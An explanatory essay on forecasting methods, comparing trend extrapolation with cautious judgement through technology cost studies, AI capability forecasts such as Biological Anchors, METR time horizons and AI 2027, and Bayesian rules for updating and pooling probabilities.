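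In early 2020, past experience badly misled most people about COVID-19. They had seen several alarms about new diseases come to nothing where they lived. On 26 February, President Trump said that the 15 known cases in the United States would soon be close to zero. The country still had fewer than 100 known cases at the start of March, but it had about 190,000 by the end of the month. Wider testing accounts for part of that rise, though deaths also climbed steeply.

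But people who simply extended the curve were also misled. If known cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have included the entire American population by early May. The actual number by then was about 1.1 million.

Epidemiologists don't extend curves this way, because they know a disease runs out of people to infect. Suppose each patient infects 2.5 others at first. In the simplest model, infections begin to fall once 60% of people are immune, since each patient then infects one other person on average (2.5 × 0.4 = 1). The same calculation applies if nobody is immune and people cut their risky contacts by 60%. In many countries, infections were falling by late April 2020, when only a small share of the population had caught the disease.

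Governments ordered some of that change in behaviour, but people made much of it voluntarily. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forecaster recalls expecting a much larger difference between countries with and without lockdowns during the pandemic than there turned out to be, because they hadn't foreseen that people would stay at home once the hospitals filled up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this "the control system". When deaths rise, people become careful and infections fall, then people relax and infections rise again. A forecaster who understood this would have expected repeated waves.

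The essay recommends checking whether a forecast describes a believable world. Its author had in effect imagined a country where everyone knew somebody with Covid-19, the hospitals were overflowing, and people were still going to restaurants as usual. The author admits that this could be hindsight. Still, the check would have shown that the doomsday equation was implausible, since it requires parents to have ever larger families on a planet with 26 billion people.

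### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

To find out how often extrapolation fails, researchers need to apply one forecasting rule to many trends. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on the costs of 62 technologies and found that Wright's law performed best. A generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, did about as well.

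The most useful study for long-range forecasters is *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Farmer and Lafond used yearly cost records for 53 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer. At each point in the records, they calculated the average change over the previous five years and assumed it would continue. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which looked up to twenty years ahead, with the real costs.

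Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a drift. The cost changes at some average rate, but each year also brings a shock, and the shocks don't cancel out. If the forecaster has *m* years of changes to learn from and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from future shocks, which nobody can avoid. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast covers more years than the past data. With five years of data, the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast of one year, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the expression, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty.

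The formula fitted the real errors well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of one year of unusually fast progress to follow another. They then used it to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. The table gives the results of their equation for several dates.

| Year | Central forecast per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
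| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

Solar module prices have followed one of the steadiest trends in the energy industry. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, but even with 33 years of data, the highest plausible price for 2030 is more than fifty times the lowest. Someone extrapolating a trend can therefore be right to expect a large improvement and still have very little idea of its size.

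Farmer and Lafond also found that trend forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 years they tested, which suggests that rates of progress are fairly stable. Technologies that improved faster also improved less predictably. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, actual progress tended to be somewhat slower than the trend implied, although there was less data at that range.

Expert forecasts have also done poorly in broader reviews. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, summarise retrospective studies in which the true value fell outside the experts' ranges far too often. Errors are easier to measure with a statistical model, but choosing the model still requires judgement. *The structure of technological learning* shows that equally defensible versions of Wright's law can give quite different costs for electrolysers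 even if they assume the same rate of learning.

Some trends change because progress speeds up. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of space launches has followed Wright's law closely, but that each doubling of experience has cut costs by more since about 2010. A forecaster who extrapolated from the earlier record would have underestimated how much costs would fall.

### Why famous failures do not give a failure rate

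Critics often cite the doomsday equation against extrapolation and the IEA's forecasts against expert judgement, but these forecasts are famous because they failed so badly. Suppose extrapolators make 1,000 forecasts and 100 fail badly. If one failure in 20 becomes famous but only one success in 200 does, people will remember five failures and four or five successes. They will conclude that the method fails badly about half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

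Systematic studies reduce this problem but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement. They identified those 13 from the complete records, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. The results therefore show how well trends continue among technologies that turned out to improve. They are less informative about a new technology, which may not turn out to be one of them.

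That group is also small. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal costs about what it did 140 years ago, and fifty years of commercial experience haven't made carbon capture and storage cheaper. Of the 53 technologies in the study, 39 were chemicals and metals, largely because a consulting firm had published their prices in 1972. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap so much that they contain far less information than the same number of independent forecasts would.

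All these studies measure costs, and even a useful technology can take decades to spread, as electric motors did in factories. Quartz reported in 2021 that adoption of renewable energy had lagged behind the fall in its cost because of politics and opposition from established energy companies.

### What the lasting trends had in common

The trends that lasted reinforced themselves. As solar panels became cheaper, more people bought them, manufacturers gained experience, and the panels became cheaper still. There were paying customers at every stage, partly because governments subsidised the early stages. The airspeed record didn't reinforce itself in this way, since a faster spy plane didn't make the next one cheaper or more desirable. Nuclear power spread quickly for a time, but its costs rose as it spread.

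In the trends that broke, growth often gave people a reason to change their behaviour. The more Covid-19 spread, the harder people tried to avoid it. The link was less direct for population, but as countries grew richer and more children survived, parents chose to have fewer. Von Foerster and his colleagues had considered only how growth helps further growth. A forecaster can look for the opposite effect by asking who will be worse off, or less interested, if the trend continues.

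Limits to a trend also matter, but only when the forecaster can say where they are. The doomsday equation required an impossible birth rate by about 2007, and anyone could have calculated that in 1960. The modellers who assumed a minimum cost for solar power had no such calculation to support it, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for any of these minimum costs.

The size and variety of the product seem to matter too. A factory can make millions of identical solar panels and learn a little from each batch, whereas engineers build nuclear plants one at a time and adapt each to its site. Meng and her colleagues found that their models predicted lower costs in 2030 than the experts did for more modular technologies, and higher costs for less modular ones. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies* adds that small units can spread faster than large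 plants, but that their spread is particularly hard to predict.

Such patterns are easy to find once the results are known, and a handful of cases would fit many other explanations. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a stricter test by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who also made better use of experts. They asked specialists to rate how complex each part of a technology was and how much it had to be customised, without asking about costs. They then used the ratings to look up how quickly the costs of similar technologies had fallen. For onshore wind, solar panels and solar thermal plants, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. Sievert and colleagues already knew those costs, though, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a technology whose future costs are unknown.

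## The record in AI forecasting

Forecasters have also predicted what AI systems would be able to do, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare cautious judgement with explicit models. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have been tested much less, so they need to be scored separately.

### Four questions from 2022

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for future events and tried to change one another's minds. They were asked whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard.

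Participants also predicted the best AI scores on three tests by June 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

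Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because all four results probably have the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models.

Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on questions about politics and economics, where expecting little change is often right. On the tournament's questions with known answers by 2025, which covered several fields, they were about as accurate as the experts, but their caution hurt their accuracy on AI in particular.

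### Biological Anchors

An explicit model from two years earlier also proved too cautious. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report known as Biological Anchors, which estimated when AI would become transformative. Scott Alexander reviews it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations. Nobody knew how much a transformative system would need, so she based several guesses on biology. One started from the computing power of a human brain. Another counted the computation in every animal brain throughout evolution, almost all of it in nematode worms. She also varied the length of the tasks the system would have to plan, from seconds to years, since longer tasks should take more computation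 to learn. She then took a weighted average of the guesses.

Next she projected growth in developers' "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were a bigger computer. She calculated this by multiplying growth in spending, in computation per dollar, and in the efficiency of algorithms. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the amount required.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s, and she gave less than a 10% chance to its arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. In 2025 John Crox compared her model's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. Her assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown about 10.7-fold a year. Over six years, the first rate gives about a 2,200-fold increase and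 the second about a 1.5 million-fold increase.

Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year, while she had assumed about 30%. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander says Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late. Nobody has yet built AGI by a definition that most people accept, so he is comparing her forecast with today's forecasts, which may also be wrong. The measurements refute her estimate of algorithmic progress, but they don't test whether her anchors gave the right estimate of how much computation is enough.

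### Where the caution came in

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had thought about it less than any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study of six image-recognition programs. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by 68% a year.

She then lengthened the halving time. Image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear score, so researchers could work directly on improving that score, but nobody could do the same for a transformative system that didn't exist yet. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. An assumption of 30% a year means a halving time of about 32 months, twice as long as in the study, while the measured rate of 200% means less than eight months.

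The blogger Nostalgebraist, an early critic of the model, pointed out that this estimate had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

The table shows how much each choice mattered. It assumes that growth must cover twelve powers of ten, which is Alexander's figure, and that the growth rate stays constant, although Cotra expected it to slow in later decades.

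| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow a trillion-fold |
|---|---|---|
| The report's figures | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| The same, with the image-recognition rate left at 68% | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| The same, with algorithms improving by 200% | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All measured figures | 10.7-fold | 12 |

In this simple version, Cotra's adjustment added about four years of error, and her source added more. The source measured algorithmic progress at matching a 2012 image program, an easy task with little room left for improvement. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

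Cotra may have wanted an answer that sounded reasonable, though this is conjecture, and her own account gives only technical reasons. The adjustment moved the forecast towards what most people already believed, and Alexander notes that the smaller errors went in the same direction. Solar experts feared being laughed at for predicting what had already happened, and a forecaster who predicted in 2020 that AGI would arrive by 2030 would have risked worse. But Cotra pointed out the weak input herself and expected readers to change it, some of them towards faster progress. Her median in the 2050s was also a bold claim at the time.

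Forecasters can make this mistake without any motive, because people who are unsure of a number tend to move it towards what seems normal. If they reduce each of four growth rates by a quarter for this reason, the product falls by about two thirds, and they have applied their commonsense prior four times. It would be better to use a best guess for each rate and weigh the result against the prior once, at the end.

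Hobbhahn also criticised the model for giving inputs such as algorithmic progress a single value instead of a range, which made its forecast too confident. A range from 30% to 200% would have spread the dates in the table over nine years. Alexander faults critics who treated the model's flaws as a reason to expect normality. An unreliable forecast can be wrong in either direction, and this one was probably too late.

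### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra had to guess how the length of a task would matter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) made this measurable by introducing the time horizon. METR's January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, uses 228 tasks, the longest of which take a person about 30 hours. Newsroom America reports that an update in November 2026 added much longer ones. METR times software engineers on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks without valid times, it uses an expert's estimate.

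Each AI system then attempts each task, typically eight times. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one half), and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. With a *β* of 0.6, a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of only about 70 minutes at 80%.

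*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every 4.7 months over that period.

Even people who worked on the trend were surprised. Cotra, a researcher at METR, made forecasts in January 2026 and within weeks thought they were too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

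METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, though, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could show the limit of its ability. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the recent acceleration is real.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how sensitive the estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is to such assumptions. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduces it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on a few machine learning problems, which Anthropic said it had not been trained on. Surprisingly, the estimate also drops, from 12 hours to nine, if METR assumes the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The better record on easy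 tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, which shortens the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's longest task times are also probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

These problems matter more for judging a single model than for the long trend. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was seven hours, then with a four-month doubling time, the model was about three months less advanced than it seemed. The rise from four minutes would still be more than a hundredfold.

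Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and question whether equal steps on the graph mean equal progress, though they don't dispute the exponential growth. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern, so there could be another easy stretch or an unusually hard one.

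### The curve that levelled off too soon

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued against METR's trend. It fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. It found that the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, had already passed on 6 June 2025.

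A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's original paper gave OpenAI's o3, released that April, a horizon of about 110 minutes. A curve with its inflection point in early June should therefore level off at roughly four hours. By Lee's figures, GPT-5.2 reached about six hours in December 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two months later. Even the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6, five hours, is above that ceiling. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but its new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

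The curve had looked better than an exponential on the data its authors used, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they had chosen it to minimise errors in the horizons themselves, while METR minimised errors in their logarithms. An error of 10% is 18 minutes on a three-hour horizon and 24 seconds on GPT-4's four-minute horizon. After squaring, the 18-minute error counts about 2,000 times as much. The most recent models therefore largely determined the shape of the curve, and only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues had warned about this error of placing a turning point too close to the present.

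Ge and colleagues were more careful than this result suggests. They wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one themselves. A later version for a machine learning conference has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they repeat in its abstract that they were not trying to establish a forecast.

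They also proposed a second model, which the early 2026 results don't refute. It treats a system's ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", which means training a model to work through a problem before answering. When one technology levels off, another can keep the product growing, as jets took over from propellers. Growth ends when no new technology arrives. In their fit, the underlying models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026.

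This second model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6 came too early to show which is more accurate. According to Newsroom America, METR's update in November 2026 still found exponential gains on some capabilities. That counts against an early plateau, though the forecasts had diverged for only four months by then. The second model also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming. Its authors say only specialists can judge that.

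Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well several curves predicted data that had not been used to fit them, which is a better test than fit to past data. On three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. A pair of straight lines with different slopes predicted best overall on those three. Both teams therefore think reasoning explains much of the recent progress, but the faster line doesn't show when the effect will run out.

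### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some explicit forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic of the term "outside view", and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the others were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario placed a year away would take about eighteen months.

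Between 2025 and mid-2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, also pushed back their date for "weakly general AI". The question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a version of the Turing test and an old video game. The delay may partly reflect doubt that anyone will run all those tests on one system, but it still shows that a crowd's forecasts can be too early as well as too late.

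By November 2026, people were grading *AI 2027* very differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), judged that events were several months ahead of its forecast. He relied on METR's investigation of Anthropic, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

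Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the estimate is right, this is another case of informed people expecting too little. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public report. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

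Naam reaches the opposite conclusion about the scenario. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* forecast overestimated these task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He also thinks Anthropic's acceleration came partly from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending explains much of it.

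Mowshowitz grades how fast models improve on a company's index of tests, while Naam grades how long a task models can finish in ordinary research. Both could be right about what they measure, but the disagreement matters because the scenario depends on progress in both.

### From test scores to the economy

Following the trend has predicted test scores better than cautious judgement, though scores have sometimes risen faster than the trend. A transformed economy also depends on the other two conditions in the extrapolator's argument: that the tests resemble valuable work and that firms adopt the machines widely. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three conditions a 50% chance, then raises the first, continued growth in performance, to 90% because of the successful forecasts. The chance of transformation rises from 12.5% to 22.5%, a large increase that still leaves it improbable. If the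 forecaster gives the other two conditions only a 20% chance each, it rises from 2% to 3.6%.

There are good reasons to doubt that the tests resemble most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's tasks contrived and its sample of human testers small and biased. METR acknowledges that every task is scored automatically, that the AI never interacts with other agents, and that few tasks penalize mistakes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most purposes.

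The time horizon also works less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take people and whether AI succeeds at them. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An AI with a 12-hour horizon in programming may therefore fail at ten-minute tasks in another job and succeed at some that take a week. In METR's latest tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, where no program can check the answer.

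Naam finds that OpenAI's real research tasks were about 33 times shorter than benchmarks implied. If both lengths were growing at the same rate, that gap would be about five doublings, or a delay of about twenty months at four months per doubling. Extrapolators could accept that delay without changing much else. But Naam also finds that the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. If that continued, the delay would keep growing. Five months is a short record, though, and researchers may give AI harder work as it improves.

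The cautious side has so far been more accurate about adoption, since growth and employment still look ordinary. This is weak evidence against a later transformation, because most extrapolators had not predicted one by 2026. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate about the near future did not have systematically different views of the long-run risk from AI.

METR's investigation of Anthropic gives a rare look at how a capable AI affects an organisation. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. It estimated that the company's progress had sped up about twofold. At a hospital or a bank, which needs outside approval before it relies on AI, even less of the individual speedup would probably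 carry over to the whole organisation.

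## How a commonsense prior should be updated

AI systems have passed many tests sooner than cautious forecasters expected, while the economy has grown at its usual pace. Someone who gives a transformation by 2040 a 2% chance has to decide how much each of these facts should change that estimate, and how to respond when a forecaster they respect extrapolates from trends and says 60%.

### Today's probability and tomorrow's

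A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one.

Carlsmith shows that you can sometimes predict the direction in which you will change your mind, although people often take this principle to rule that out. Suppose you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will tell you. There is a 99% chance that you will soon be slightly more confident. That doesn't justify raising your confidence now, because the 1% chance that it will drop to zero balances the likely small rise.

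His main example concerns an AI catastrophe. Writing in 2023, he imagines someone who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall probability is therefore

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

This person has an 80% chance of becoming more worried by 8 points and a 20% chance of becoming less worried by 32 points. The expected rise and the expected fall are both 6.4 points, so the average change is zero.

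People go wrong when they misjudge how they will react to news they expect. Before GPT-6 is released, someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it isn't. If they think it is 80% likely to be scary smart, that makes 18% overall. The model then turns out to be scary smart, as they expected, but their estimate jumps to 50%. A bookmaker could profit from this. Beforehand, the person would have agreed that, if GPT-6 proved scary smart, they would sell a ticket paying $100 in a catastrophe for $30, since they expected to value it at $20. Once they see the model, they value the ticket at $50, so the bookmaker could sell it back to them for more than $30.

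Carlsmith found this problem in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance of the kind of AI that could cause one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 8%, so he was in effect predicting that if he saw such machines, he would feel about 92% sure of being safe. He realised he would feel less sure than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

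A sceptic about transformation can make the same check. Suppose they think transformation has a 2% chance of happening, and that there is an 80% chance AI will soon complete month-long projects by itself. If AI does so, their 2% should rise to at most 2.5%, even if transformation can't happen without that step. If they suspect they would actually say 15% at that point, and still think so after some reflection, they should say at least 12% today.

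### The waterfall

Evidence tends to move people towards the truth, so someone who thinks a claim is false should usually expect to become surer of that. If the claim has a deadline, they should also become surer as time passes and the event hasn't happened. A forecaster who gives a technology a 2% chance of arriving by 2040, spread evenly over the years until then, should be at about 1% if it hasn't arrived when half the time has passed.

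There are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with a good one. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after the first mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. After a mile, you will probably have seen no sign, and that chance will rise to 10%. You can therefore predict that you will become more afraid of something that probably won't happen. If the waterfall then turns out to be small, your fear will go away.

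Someone who believes in social inertia but expects AI to keep improving may be in this position. Each new ability removes one way a transformation could fail to happen, so their estimate of its probability should rise slowly for a while even if they are right.

The increase has to be small, though. In the boat example it is two percentage points, from 8% to 10%. Someone who moves from 8% to 50% after seeing no sign is reacting to something else, since they had already given seeing no sign an 80% chance. They may have noticed something new about the river, or the 8% may have been wrong from the start.

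### How far a small probability can grow

The averaging rule also limits how often a small probability can become a large one. Let *p* be a forecaster's present probability and *q* the chance that it will ever reach *x* times *p*. Suppose they write down their probability the first time it reaches that level. If it never does, they wait until the question is settled and write down the final value. The number they write is at least *xp* in the first case and can't be below zero in the second. Its average must equal *p*, so

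*p* ≥ *q* × *xp*, and therefore *q* ≤ 1/*x*

A probability has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. Someone who gives a transformation by 2040 a 2% chance should therefore expect at most a 50% chance of ever raising that estimate to 4%, and at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 20%.

| Later probability | Highest chance they can give to ever reaching it |
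|---|---|
| 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% |

The limit is tighter over a shorter period. If a forecaster expects their estimate to be about 1% in 2030 unless something raises it to 20% by then, the chance of that increase can't exceed about 5%.

A rise to 20% would not by itself prove that the original 2% forecast was wrong. If evidence arrives gradually, a well-calibrated forecaster who makes 100 separate forecasts of 2% should see about ten of them climb to 20% at some point, and about two of those ten come true.

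The bound is most useful against people who are waiting for a respected source to endorse a claim. Carlsmith imagines someone who will keep their probability of catastrophe below 0.1% until a leading journal publishes the argument for it. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and that it would take them above 1%, they should already be above 0.1%. Similarly, a sceptic might say they will believe in explosive growth when most economists do. If they think there is a 20% chance that most economists will believe in it within five years, and would then put its probability at 30%, they can't consistently put it below 6% now.

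The same limit applies to drops in confidence. Someone 98% sure of a transformation by 2040 can assign at most a 10% chance to their confidence ever falling to 80% or lower.

### Where the precision runs out

Someone who assigns a very small probability to an event must also be extremely confident that they will never come to think it much more likely. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. Anyone who meant that figure strictly could assign at most a one in 50,000 chance to ever raising their estimate to 1%. Thorstad later called the figure too generous, but he also doubts that estimating this risk makes methodological sense, which may be the more important disagreement.

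Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on such calculations. He imagines a person who is asked for the probability that the next American president will be a potato. They try one in 10⁵⁰ and then, after some mockery, one in 10⁴⁰. According to the bound, they should have been 99.99999999% sure that they would never make that change. But they had learned nothing new about potatoes. They had no such number in mind to begin with, and the bound applies only to probabilities that someone has actually thought through.

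More ordinary probabilities also fluctuate. Carlsmith's worry about AI varies from day to day, and Grace suggests that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. The averaging rule can help detect when this is happening. A rise from 20% to 30% should have at most a 2/3 chance, and a fall back to 20% at most a 7/8 chance, so ten such rises in a row, each followed by a fall, should have a chance of less than 0.5%. Someone whose estimate swings like that every month is probably responding to whichever consideration they thought of last, and would do better to report the average of their estimates than the latest one.

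Probably nobody can tell a 2% chance of a transformation by 2040 from a 1% or a 4% chance. A forecaster also shouldn't defend the 2% merely because they once said it. If the estimate was careless, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting a better number, even if the change is bigger than a consistent Bayesian would have expected to make.

### Evidence that separates the possibilities

"No transformation" could mean that AI progress stalls, or that it continues while society adopts the results slowly. News can nearly rule out one of these without being evidence against the other.

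The table shows how this works for two observations a forecaster might make by 2032. Benchmarks "saturate" if AI systems get nearly full marks on today's hardest tests. Productivity "accelerates" if output per hour across the economy grows at twice its usual rate for several years. The starting probabilities and chances are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance that benchmarks saturate | Chance that productivity accelerates | Probability after benchmarks saturate | Probability after both |
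|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 40% | 20% | 5% | 13% | 6% |
| Capability grows but diffusion is slow | 58% | 90% | 10% | 84% | 73% |
| Rapid transformation | 2% | 95% | 80% | 3% | 21% |

To calculate the fifth column, we multiply each starting probability by the chance that benchmarks saturate under that hypothesis. The products are 8%, 52.2% and 1.9%, which add up to 62.1%. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities. For the last column, we repeat the calculation with the chances for productivity, assuming that the two observations are independent once we know which hypothesis is true.

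Saturated benchmarks cut the probability of a stall by about two thirds, but nearly all of the lost probability goes to slow diffusion. Good scores were likely under both slow diffusion and rapid transformation, so the likelihood ratio between them is only 95/90, or about 1.06. For accelerating productivity the ratio is 8, and that evidence alone would have raised the chance of transformation from 2% to 17%.

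The effect of a benchmark on a forecast therefore depends on how likely the forecaster thought a stall was. If the forecaster had given a stall only 5% and slow diffusion 93%, saturated benchmarks would have raised the probability of transformation from 2% to 2.2%. Showing Narayanan and Kapoor one rising curve after another answers an objection they didn't make. Further curves add even less if they all rise for the same reason.

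Productivity is a good test, but its results come late. It also sometimes accelerates for unrelated reasons, which is partly why slow diffusion has a 10% chance of producing the same result. A forecaster needs earlier signs that still separate the second hypothesis from the third, such as AI's share of working hours or how much correction its work needs in an ordinary office.

### Combining a hunch with an extrapolation

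Sometimes a forecaster has two finished probability estimates instead of a prior and some evidence. Suppose their intuition gives 2%, an extrapolation gives 60%, and they trust both equally. The simple average is 31%.

The main alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 60% means 3 to 2. Averaging their logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

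√(1/49 × 3/2) ≈ 0.175

Odds of 0.175 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 15%, half the plain average.

Averaging probabilities is correct when exactly one of two models is right and nobody knows which. If one model gives 2% and the other 60%, each figure then has a 50% chance of being right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%.

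Averaging log odds makes more sense when both figures come from people who have already weighed everything they know, including the chance that their own model is wrong. It has outperformed the plain average in large comparisons of real forecasts, though few of those questions can have resembled a technological transformation. It also gives the same result whether the forecaster combines the figures before or after updating them. If both sources learn something with a likelihood ratio of 4, the combined figure becomes 41% either way. With plain averages, updating first gives 47% and combining first gives 64%, and the two results match only if the forecaster also shifts weight towards whichever model better predicted the new evidence.

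Averaging log odds gives too much influence to probabilities near zero. If the intuitive estimate were 0.01% instead of 2%, the plain average would barely change, from 31% to 30%, but the log-odds average would fall from 15% to 1.2%. Since people pick tiny numbers carelessly, this lets one sceptic override everyone else.

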